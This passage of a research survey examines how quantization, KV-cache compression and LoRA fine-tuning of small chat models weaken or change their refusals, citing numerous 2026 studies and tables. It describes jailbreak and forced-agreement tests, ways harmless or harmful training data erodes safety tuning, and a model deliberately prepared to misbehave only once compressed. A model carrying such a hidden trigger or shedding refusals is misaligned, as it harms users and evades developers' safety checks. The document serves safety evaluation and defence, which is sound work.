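The file stores a four-bit level number for each weight. For the whole block, it also stores the lowest value and the spacing between levels, called the scale factor. To recover the first weight, the computer calculates 8 × 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.10. Quantization changes each weight in this block by at most 0.025, half the spacing.

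One large weight makes rounding coarser for the whole block. If the fourth weight were 2.70 instead of 0.45, the levels would be 0.20 apart, and 0.12, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.19 would all become 0.10. Smaller blocks reduce this effect but need more scale factors. In the files tested in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), the scale factors bring "4-bit" storage to 4.5 bits per weight with blocks of 64, and to 5 bits with blocks of 32.

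The company's 3-billion-parameter model takes up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, about 1.7 at 4.5 bits, and 1.5 at exactly 4 bits. On a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, this reduction determines whether the model can run alongside the editor.

### GGUF k-quants, AWQ and GPTQ

Most 4-bit files that people download are made with one of three methods. One is k-quants, a family of rounding schemes for GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. The number after the Q in a scheme's name is the approximate number of bits per weight, so Q4_K_M is a medium-sized 4-bit version, and Q8_0, an older and simpler scheme, uses 8 bits. Because k-quants keep some weights at higher precision, Q4_K_M averages about 4.85 bits per weight, according to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a project report on local models. Basic k-quants need only the model's weights.

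AWQ and GPTQ also run sample text through the model. AWQ finds the channels that carry the largest values and scales their weights so that rounding affects them less. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting those it has not yet rounded to offset the error so far. Both methods aim to keep the model's internal calculations close to the original's, without distinguishing weights that matter for refusals from those that matter for grammar.

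### How refusals change while fluency stays the same

People who compress models usually check perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text, averaged over every token. But whether a model refuses a request depends mostly on the first few tokens of its reply, because it will usually go on to decline after an apology and to help after "Sure". Suppose the original model gives a 51 percent chance to a token that opens a refusal and 49 percent to "Sure". If rounding the weights shifts those figures to 49 and 51, the most likely answer changes from refusing to helping. Shifts of that size would barely affect perplexity averaged over a few thousand tokens of ordinary prose.

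Kaya gave harmful requests to three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and to their 8-bit versions, forcing each reply to begin with a few words of agreement. The 8-bit versions predicted ordinary text about as well as the originals, but only 7 to 35 percent of their replies matched the original's token for token. The verdict on whether the model had complied changed for 3 to 10 percent of requests. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful answers hardly changed.

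A few altered answers therefore don't show that compression has weakened a model. The changes would have to be mostly toward less safe answers. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the term "security drift" for a change in a model's safety properties caused by making it more efficient, and stress that the drift can be an improvement. Task scores can stay the same whether safety improves or declines.

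### Kadadekar's 51 combinations

Kadadekar (2026), an independent researcher, asked in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* whether someone who has checked that a compressed model still writes well can skip testing its refusals. The study covered six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: two from Llama 3.2, two from Qwen2.5, plus Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. It included 40 GGUF versions of these models, from 16 bits down to 2, and 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. Banterhearts' report documents the same data in more detail, including the 220 harmful prompts used to measure most of the refusal rates. Some were plain requests and others were jailbreaks, which are worded to get around refusals.

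In 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, the main quality score held steady or rose while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Kadadekar calls these "hidden-danger" cases because a quality check would have passed them. Refusals fell most in Llama 3.2 1B, by 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ. They also fell in the other four versions. The two Qwen2.5 1.5B versions among those four also lost quality, so a quality check would have caught them.

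The table gives the change in refusal rate for the four smallest models, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell comes from a program that looks for stock refusal phrases. The second comes from another language model, Gemma 3 12B, which judged the replies.

| Model | GGUF Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3 / −1 | −62 / −37 | −68 / −44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −10 / 0 | −23 / −23 | −21 / −22 |
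| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −4 / −1 | −25 / −16 | −48 / −30 |
| Phi-2 | −4 / +3 | not made | −55 / −28 |

Most GGUF versions at 4 bits or more changed little, and by the judge's count none moved by more than 3 points. File size doesn't explain the gap between GGUF and the other two formats, AWQ and GPTQ. In all four models, GGUF versions at 3.5 bits per weight refused more often than AWQ and GPTQ versions at about 4 bits.

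Kadadekar recommends testing quality and safety side by side, and treats Q5_K_M as the smallest format that deserves some provisional trust. One Q4_K_M file, of Phi-2, failed the study's screen because its truthfulness score rose by 11 points on a 50-question test. That is a weak reason to fail it, since the score improved and Banterhearts warns that the test can't reliably detect a change smaller than about 28 points.

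### Prasad and Pal's 161 configurations

Later the same month, Prasad and Pal (2026) reported in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* that ordinary compression is usually harmless. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They ran each version at six temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the program picks each next token), for a total of 161 configurations and about 322,000 replies. A panel of six language models judged the replies.

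Prasad and Pal measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer. With 4-bit storage, it stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, where it nearly doubled from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. SmolLM3-3B was also the weakest of the nine before compression, so they concluded that 4-bit and 8-bit storage can be reasonable for models with strong safety tuning.

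They found temperature more worrying than compression. High temperatures made vulnerable models inconsistent. At a temperature of 1.0, the measure of unstable decisions reached 53 percent, even where average attack success had changed only modestly. The combined effect of high temperature and compression was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and otherwise not much larger.

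### Why the June studies disagree

Both studies include AWQ at 4 bits, so the formats alone can't account for the disagreement. The choice of models explains some of it. Kadadekar's largest falls are in very small or old models, and SmolLM3-3B has only 3 billion parameters. But Prasad and Pal's explanation, a weak starting point, doesn't fit Llama 3.2 1B, which the judge counted as refusing every harmful request before compression.

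The choice of measure matters more than it might seem. Kadadekar's headline figures come from the phrase-matching program, which knows about 15 patterns and misses many polite or unusual refusals. It scored the 8-bit Mistral 7B at 24 percent, where the judge found 91. Compression can change how a model words its refusals as well as how often it refuses, and then the program sees a collapse that is partly a change of phrasing. The GPTQ version of Phi-2 refused 3 percent of the time by phrases and 42 percent by the judge. For Llama 3.2 1B, the judge's falls of 37 and 44 points are still very bad, but they are well short of 62 and 68. (The judge isn't always the milder of the two. Its largest change for an AWQ file was 57 points, which must belong to one of the 7-billion-parameter models, where phrase matching found falls of 14 and 16.)

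A model's refusal rate can also fall without its attack success rate rising. A damaged model that answers a request for malware with nonsense has neither refused nor helped. Kadadekar's main measure would count that reply as a loss of safety, but Prasad and Pal's should not.

Kadadekar's 16-bit baselines ran in Ollama along with the other GGUF files, while the AWQ and GPTQ versions ran in Transformers, a different program. The comparison that produced the alarming results therefore involved different software as well as different weights. For the two largest models, the baseline was an 8-bit file.

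One result suggests that this affected the scores. When compressed with AWQ or GPTQ, Llama 3.2 1B scored about 26 points higher than the original model on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a text shares with a reference text. Rounding a model's weights should not make it that much better at anything. Banterhearts attributes the gain to the model writing longer and fuller text once it stops refusing. But Kadadekar describes the quality and safety tests as separate sets, and a model has little reason to refuse ordinary quality prompts. The two programs may instead have wrapped the prompts differently before passing them to the model, which could raise one score and lower the other. Neither document settles which explanation is right.

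The person who makes the quantized file also has some influence on how safely the model behaves. Banterhearts made its own AWQ and GPTQ files, using two common tools at their default settings and blocks of 128 weights, and warns that other settings might give different results. A file that a developer has tuned and checked before publishing could behave better, as could the same model quantized in blocks of 64.

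Finally, all of these results depend on automated judges. Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 items. It agreed with the first on 90 percent of them and didn't overturn any of the hidden-danger cases, so the result is unlikely to be due to one unusual judge. Prasad and Pal's panel of six judges gives similar protection. However, different judges can make the same mistakes. In one of Kaya's tests, on Qwen2.5-3B, the automated judge found harm in 21 percent of replies and a human found it in 38 percent. Many of the disputed replies had started to comply just before they reached the length limit. Kaya was the only human rater, so the human labels aren't a perfect standard either.

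### The rounding error of each file

Kaya's main experiment tests a possible explanation for the conflicting audits. A 4-bit file is the original model plus a particular set of small errors, like those in the last column of the table of eight weights. Any errors of that size might weaken refusals, or the effect might depend on exactly which weights changed and in which direction.

Quantization to 4 bits made one of the three models less safe and another more cautious. When Kaya forced Qwen2.5-3B to begin its reply with eight tokens of agreement, the 4-bit version gave harmful content in 24.2 percent of cases, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. Based on human labels, the rise was 19 points, with a wide margin of error. Llama 3.2 3B didn't change on that test, but when it was given jailbreak prompts and left to begin its own reply, it complied 34.8 percent of the time at 4 bits, compared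 with 45.0 percent at 16 bits. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

Kaya then built altered versions of the two models that had changed. Some had the same rounding errors, shuffled among the weights in each block, and others had random noise of equal size. One version of each model had every error reversed, so that in the block above, 0.12 would move up to 0.14 instead of down to 0.10. The shuffled and random versions shifted in both directions, and their average shift was close to zero. Reversing the errors reversed the direction of the shift, although neither reversed version individually differed significantly from its original. Doubling the errors roughly doubled the shift. The size of the errors therefore mattered less than their pattern.

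Two people who compress the same model to 4 bits with different tools may get files that refuse at different rates. Kaya saw this happen. An AWQ version of Qwen2.5-3B showed almost the same rise in harmful answers as the version made by simple rounding, while an AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B did not become more cautious. Q4_K_M versions of both models behaved like their originals.

In these tests, perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal changes in safety behavior. A version of Llama 3.2 3B with quantization errors half the normal size predicted text almost exactly as well as the original but complied with the jailbreak prompts 5.8 percentage points less often. MXFP4 damaged text prediction more than any other format in all three models but had no effect on Qwen2.5-3B's forced replies.

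The 4-bit Llama was more cautious, but this was not quite an improvement, because it also refused about 6 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. It seems to have become more likely to refuse requests in that style without getting better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones.

Kaya's result explains why surveys of compressed models give mixed findings like Prasad and Pal's, but it explains Kadadekar's less well. If each file had an equal chance of moving refusals up or down, refusals would fall in all eleven about once in 2,000 attempts. (The eleven files come from only six models, so they are not fully independent, but this would still be quite a coincidence.) Several of the falls are also far larger than any change Kaya found in a compressed model. Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found losses of more than 20 points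 under both AWQ and GPTQ, while Kaya found no significant change under AWQ and slightly fewer harmful answers under GPTQ. The prompts and block sizes differed, but something systematic, such as the tools, their settings or the change of program, probably lowered Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ results. Kaya ran 16-bit baselines in both programs and found no significant difference between them, which makes Kaya's comparison easier to trust.

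Across seven different models, neither study found a significant or sizeable change in refusals at Q4_K_M, apart from changes in phrase counts that the judge did not confirm.

### Larger models and other languages

Quantization may weaken safety tuning less in larger models. *MOMAT* (2026) reports tests of two models with 4-bit weights on two sets of harmful prompts. Attack success rose by 4.4 and 3.0 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell slightly in the 13-billion-parameter model. One pair of models is weak evidence, and both are larger than anything likely to run on a phone. If the pattern extends to smaller models, quantization would weaken their safety tuning more.

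Tests in English may also miss some of the damage. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) gave three models the same harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The figures are the percentages of safe replies from the original, AWQ and GPTQ versions, in that order.

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
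| Gemma 7B | 92.9 / 93.7 / 93.4 | 50.9 / 45.3 / 43.9 | 57.1 / 56.0 / 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3 / 80.6 / 78.7 | 15.2 / 9.6 / 6.9 | 31.9 / 24.7 / 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1 / 87.7 / 87.0 | 81.3 / 80.2 / 74.5 | 81.4 / 77.6 / 72.3 |

In English, compression had almost no effect on two of the models. In Korean and Arabic, every AWQ and GPTQ version gave fewer safe replies than its original. Some of the loss may reflect a general decline in ability, since nonsensical replies were counted separately from safe ones. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.1 8B appears to be a broken file, because its score on multiple-choice safety questions also dropped from 76.5 to 34.7 percent. The 8-bit versions mostly stayed much closer to the originals.

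For Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the gaps in safe-reply rates between English and the other two languages are much larger than the effects of compression. Before compression, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies to 83 percent of the English requests and 15 percent of the Korean ones. If the six-person company has customers in Seoul, it couldn't rely on the developer's English results even for the original model.

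### Compressing the KV cache

A running model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token of the text so far. This working memory, the KV cache, grows with the length of the conversation and can take up a lot of memory for a long file of source code, so many programs can also compress it. Compressing the cache does not change the model file, so a product maker could test the file carefully and still end up with a model that refuses less often because of a setting in the program that runs it.

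Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, kept the weights of 11 models at 16 bits, compressed only the cache, and counted how many of the original refusals turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. Qwen2.5 7B lost 90.3 percent, but its perplexity had already risen sharply at 6 bits, so anyone checking it would have noticed a problem. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8 percent at 3 bits and 91.8 percent at 2. No setting below 8 bits was safe for every model.

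An 8-bit cache could also weaken refusals, depending on its format. In simulation, Qwen2.5 7B lost only 0.2 percent of its refusals with an evenly spaced 8-bit cache. But it lost 30.3 percent with an 8-bit format offered by vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers. That format keeps fewer digits of each number to cover a wider range. The models tested had at least 3.8 billion parameters, so the results barely extend to the small models discussed here.

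Xu and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to a problem like the one in the block containing 2.70. A few channels in the cache carry very large values. If one scale factor covers a whole layer, those values set the spacing, and rounding erases much of the detail in channels with smaller values. In some models, the smaller values carry the signal for refusing, so using separate scale factors for small groups of channels restores most refusals. In other models, the signal lies in the channels with large values or spreads across many layers, and finer scales help less. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a conference version of the work, attributes these differences to how developers trained the models after the initial training, not to their architecture. The researchers' repair procedure identifies a model's type, then either applies finer scales or leaves the most sensitive layers at 16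 bits. It takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor and recovered up to 97 percent of the lost refusals.

### Compression designed to preserve refusals

Al Hakim and colleagues tried to protect safety tuning while compressing the weights. Their method, Critical Weight Protection, scores each weight by how strongly it affects the model's behaviour on harmful prompts and on a test of social bias, subtracts its importance for ordinary text, and leaves the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies to 66 percent of the Korean requests, compared with 10 percent under ordinary AWQ and 15 percent for the original model.

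A compressed model being four times safer than the original is odd, and suggests that the method may have done more than preserve existing behaviour. An obvious check is whether the model now refuses harmless Korean requests too. The method also makes the file much larger. The main results keep 60 percent of the weights at 16 bits, for an average of 11.2 bits per weight, so a model with 3 billion parameters would take about 4.2 gigabytes instead of 1.5. An ordinary 8-bit file, which the company could ship instead, would be smaller than that. Protecting only 20 percent of the weights would reduce the file to 2.4 gigabytes. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, that setting still lowered attack success on a set of English requests, but the score on the multiple-choice safety questions fell by nearly 3 points.

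A modifier can repair the model after compression instead of protecting the weights in advance. *Q-resafe* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, finds the weights most important to safety in a compressed model and retrains it to prefer safe answers. *Q-realign* (2026), by Tan and colleagues, restores safety tuning during compression, and *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), by Wee and colleagues, builds a similar aim into the compression itself. For models fine-tuned after compression, Le's *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* proposes moving the weights back towards values associated with safe behaviour.

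These methods need examples of harmful requests, extra computation and some skill, so someone who makes a GGUF file with a single command is unlikely to use them. A model developer could apply them once and publish an official 4-bit version, which would probably protect more people than asking everyone who modifies the model to do it.

### What a product maker can infer about an untested file

Suppose the six-person company has no test results for its 4-bit file. If the file is a Q4_K_M, its refusals are probably close to those of the model the company compressed. This guess is based on seven other models, none of which had the company's LoRA training. If the company used AWQ, GPTQ or another 4-bit method, it can't safely guess even whether refusals rose or fell. Most such files may be fine, as Prasad and Pal found, but the attack success rate nearly doubled for SmolLM3-3B, which is the same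 size as the company's model.

An 8-bit file is probably safer. Kaya found no significant change in any 8-bit version, and the largest change in Kadadekar's data was 2.6 points by the judge's count. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the 8-bit file takes up about 3.2 gigabytes instead of 1.7, and only some customers' laptops would have room for the difference.

The company can learn very little about refusals from good perplexity or coding scores, or from somebody else's audit of "the same model at 4 bits" unless it covers the same file. Files from strangers carry a further risk. Dong, Li and Guo showed that a model can be deliberately prepared to behave well at full precision and misbehave once compressed. The company can only find out how its file behaves by running it and the 16-bit version on the same prompts, with the program and cache setting that customers will use.

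Even if a compressed model behaves exactly like the original, it is only as safe as the original, which may not be very safe. *Could Mobile AI be Exploited?* (Nakka, Dani and Saxena, 2024) compared small models for phones with larger ones on servers, and found that the small ones produced more stereotyped, privacy-breaching and harmful text. The small models also answered harmful requests without any jailbreak. Those models are now old, but in Kaya's tests the unquantized 16-bit Llama 3.2 3B still complied with 45 percent of the jailbreak prompts.

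## How fine-tuning affects safety tuning

Before compressing the model, the six-person company trained it with LoRA on its own code examples, so the compressed model was no longer the one its developer had tested. The examples were harmless, but researchers have known since 2023 that even harmless training data can make a model refuse less. It is still unclear how often this happens to small models. In measurements from 2026, one 8-billion-parameter model lost most of its refusals after training on 100 harmless examples, while a 3-billion-parameter model refused more after training than before.

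### LoRA on one graphics card

A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA keeps each original matrix, W, fixed and adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, a typical size in a 3-billion-parameter model. That makes 9,437,184 weights. B could have 3,072 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 3,072 columns. Each then holds 49,152 numbers, so training adjusts 98,304 numbers in total, about 1 percent of the original. Multiplying B by A gives a full-sized matrix, which the program adds to W. The 16 is the rank of the correction. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but takes more memory. (Most programs also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor.)

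LoRA mainly saves memory. For every weight it adjusts, a typical training program stores the weight, the direction in which to move it, and two running averages of earlier moves. At 16 bits each, these four values take up 24 gigabytes for a model with 3 billion parameters. That would fill an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, leaving no memory to process the training text. With LoRA, the program needs 6 gigabytes for the frozen weights, a little more for A and B, and some working memory for the text. For *Q-realign*, Tan and colleagues measured 28.3 gigabytes with LoRA and 68.4 without it in a 7-billion-parameter model.

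After training, the company can calculate W + BA and save the result. The merged file is the same size as the original and runs in the same programs, so a customer cannot easily tell that anyone retrained it. The training also takes very little computation, far less than the level at which European Union guidance treats whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

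*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported this effect in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are long out of date, but other researchers have since found the same effect in newer ones. Researchers still disagree about its cause.

One early explanation was that a few harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones would. If that were the whole problem, a company could find those examples and leave them out. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. After full fine-tuning on 100 random examples, the model gave harmful answers to 76 percent of harmful requests. Choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety lowered the figure only to 53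 percent with one ranking method and 67 percent with another.

Guo and colleagues think the retrained model still recognises a harmful request but no longer refuses it. They examined which words each layer of the model favoured and found that the signal for refusing still rose through the middle layers after retraining, but the signal for complying rose higher. They also found that starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one version of the model, and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in a version with more safety tuning. The phrase doesn't teach the model what is dangerous, so the model must have kept some of that knowledge after retraining.

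In another of their experiments, copying the final layer's state from the original model into the retrained one restored 97 percent of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where the damage was, because that state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would probably have worked regardless. Tan and colleagues found signs of wider damage in Llama 2 7B. After fine-tuning, the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests became more alike in most layers, especially if the training data included some harmful examples.

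Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account of why training on an unrelated task should affect refusals. Refusals seem to depend on a small number of directions, meaning particular combinations of changes to the model's billions of weights. Training on maths problems, for example, should at first move the weights in other directions. But the best direction for learning maths changes as the weights move, so their path curves and can turn towards the directions that refusals depend on.

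They prove that, under certain conditions, the drift into those directions grows at least as fast as γt², where t is training time and γ measures how strongly the path bends towards them. The damage grows with the square of the drift multiplied by λ, which measures how sensitive refusals are to such changes, so it is at least of the order of λγ²t⁴. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could explain why refusals seem stable for a while and then collapse.

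The result applies only early in training, and only if the path bends towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure the fourth-power growth, but they did test a score meant to predict which datasets will do damage, based on how far training moves the weights in the sensitive directions. The score mostly worked for full fine-tuning but not for LoRA, which a small company is likely to use.

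### Results for models under 4 billion parameters

Springer and colleagues ran their experiments on two models small enough to run on a laptop. A judge model scored the models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
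| Summaries of chats | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 everyday instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA on only a hundred maths problems made Qwen3 1.7B much more harmful but hardly changed the harmfulness of Llama 3.2 3B. Two of the Llama model's LoRA scores are slightly lower than its score before fine-tuning, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

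Poor training data was far worse for the Llama model. LoRA training on risky financial advice raised its score to 4.71, close to the 4.89 it reached after training on openly harmful examples. Betley and colleagues earlier found that training much larger models on insecure code could make them behave badly in unrelated conversations. Companies that collect code examples from the internet therefore have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to remove code with security holes.

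The broadest of the 2026 studies, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, comes from Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada. They fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA settings for each combination. They saved every model after each of five epochs, or passes through the data, which gave 400 versions. They tested these on 1,840 harmful requests from four collections and judged the responses mainly with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

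Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and less common after that. By the last epoch, only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning. The two 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as before, and Qwen3 4B was less harmful, though it had started out by far the worst. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers from whichever version did best at the task it was trained for, since a product maker would probably ship that one.

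| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 27.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| School maths problems | 11.2 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 48.7 | 6.5 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17.1 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 7.1 |

The two very high figures, 48.7 and 35.8, are probably misleading. The multiple-choice data taught the models to answer with a single letter, and they began answering harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though answering "C" to a request for malware gives no help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring whether a retrained model still writes coherently, so that a loss of ability isn't mistaken for a loss of safety. One-word replies may also explain some of the low scores after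 true-or-false training.

Qwen3 4B's improvement in safety after fine-tuning on the maths and reasoning data is harder to dismiss, because those datasets contain full written answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety tends to recover in later epochs.

### Larger rises in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters

Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, found a much bigger effect in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They trained each model with LoRA on 12 harmless datasets and tested it on three collections of harmful requests. Average rates of harmful answers rose from under 5 percent to between 19 and 31 percent, depending on the model and the collection.

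Fine-tuning can also make a small model refuse more often. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, one epoch of LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples raised the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 82 to 95 percent. Qwen3 4B refused all 100 test requests before training and 99 afterward.

Alpaca is useful for comparison because several groups trained models on it with LoRA. Each figure is the percentage of harmful requests that a model answered or did not refuse.

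| Model | Tested by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Li and colleagues | 18 | 5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Li and colleagues | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Guo and colleagues | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen2 7B | Aliev and colleagues | 5 | 33 |
| Llama 3 8B | Aliev and colleagues | 4 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Guo and colleagues | 6 | 45 |

The table shows that large rises in harmfulness in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models are a poor guide to what will happen to a 3-billion-parameter one. It doesn't establish that small models are less vulnerable. The results for the two smallest models come from one group, which trained for a single epoch and used its own test requests, and Qwen3 1.7B did become more harmful after only 100 Alpaca examples.

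### Data, epochs, judges and starting safety

The training data explains much of the variation within each study. On one collection of harmful requests, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 0.8 percent of the time after Aliev and colleagues trained it to sort news stories, and 85.6 percent of the time after they trained it on general instructions. Training on competition maths had little effect on that model, while Dolly, another set of general instructions, raised the figure to 64 percent. General instruction data may do more damage because every example shows the model answering helpfully right away, whatever the request. The company's code examples also do this, but the results above don't show how training on harmless source code affects refusals.

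The amount of training also matters. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples made Llama 3.1 8B slightly safer, with 2.4 percent of its answers harmful, but that 5,000 examples raised the figure to 44.8 percent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the most harm early in training. Both findings can be right, because Guo's group varied the number of examples while Vishnubhotla's varied the number of passes over them. A company can't assume from either finding that stopping early or training longer will protect refusals.

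Some of the worst figures come from training that also damaged the model in other ways. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers to 75.4 percent, but it also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 69 to 55 percent. After 5,000 examples the MMLU score was 28 percent, close to guessing, which any company would notice. The LoRA result at 5,000 examples is more worrying, because the MMLU score fell only to 65 percent and the model would still have looked usable.

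Changing the judge or the test requests can reverse a finding. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B trained on maths problems appeared safer than the original model on one of four collections of requests and less safe on another. They also compared Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, with a classifier that checks whether the model complied. For Llama 3.2 1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions, with harmful content falling over the five epochs while compliance rose. Both measures could be accurate, since a model can comply with a request without producing anything harmful.

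Finally, a model that starts out unsafe has more room to improve. Qwen3 4B gave harmful answers to 27 percent of the requests from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, and fine-tuning made it safer. In the survey by Li and colleagues, it started with a perfect score, so it could only get worse. The starting point also depends on the test. In the same survey, before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 3B refused 82 percent of one set of harmful requests, 74 percent of another, and at most 2 percent of a third set consisting of jailbreaks. A model's refusal rate therefore means very little unless the person quoting it also says which requests they used.

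### Keeping refusals during training, and repairing them afterwards

SafeLoRA corrects the LoRA update after training. Many developers release two versions of a model: a base version, which only continues text, and a chat version with safety tuning. SafeLoRA subtracts one from the other to estimate the directions in which safety tuning moved the weights. If a layer's LoRA update departs too far from those directions, SafeLoRA replaces it with the part that lies along them. This needs no harmful examples or further training, but it only works if the developer published both versions.

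Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA usually made Llama models safer but worse at their task. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on science questions, harmful answers fell from 10.8 to 8.3 percent, but accuracy fell from 55 to 47 percent, a large loss for that gain in safety. On maths problems, the same model lost only 3 points of accuracy, and harmful answers fell from 11.2 to 7.2 percent. Qwen3 4B became both safer and more accurate at maths with SafeLoRA, while Qwen3 8B became less safe and slightly less accurate on science questions. A company could try SafeLoRA cheaply but would have to test the resulting model.

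SaLoRA instead works during training, restricting the LoRA update so that the model's internal response to harmful requests changes as little as possible. In the survey, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate after harmless training was 99 percent with SaLoRA and 95 percent with ordinary LoRA, which left little room for improvement. When Li and colleagues replaced 5 percent of the training data with harmful examples, the refusal rate fell to 16 percent with SaLoRA and 4 percent with ordinary LoRA.

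Harmful examples can get into a dataset by accident, so this weakness matters to honest companies too. Defenses that work on larger models may also work less well on smaller ones. Lisa, another method, alternates between training on the task and training on safe answers. When Tan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a film-review task with 10 percent harmful examples, Lisa cut the rate of harmful answers from 57 to 22 percent. Li and colleagues used the same task and share of harmful examples with Llama 3.2 3B, and Lisa cut the rate only from 89 to 79 percent. The two studies used different tests and training settings, but a company with a 3-billion-parameter model should probably expect a result closer to the second.

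Tan and colleagues designed Q-realign for a model that someone has already fine-tuned and is about to compress. They first train a simple classifier for each layer of the original model to separate the internal states for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. During compression, they choose rounding settings that keep the states for harmless requests nearly the same as before and move those for harmful requests back to the harmful side of the classifier's dividing line.

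With Llama 2 7B, this repair reduced the rate of harmful answers after harmless Alpaca training from 3.1 to 0.8 percent. When 5 percent of the training data was harmful, the rate fell from 40.4 to 7.9 percent, compared with 36.7 percent using SafeLoRA. Accuracy on the task dropped by less than a point in both cases. The repair took about 40 minutes and 7 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090. A team of six could easily manage that, but Tan and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mainly in an 8-bit format, so the company would have to test for itself whether the repair works on a 4-bit model half that size.

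The easiest repair is to train the model briefly on refusals. After fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring harmful answers back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000, they needed 50. Scores for general ability mostly did not fall, but the tests were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so a model that had started refusing harmless requests could still do well on them.

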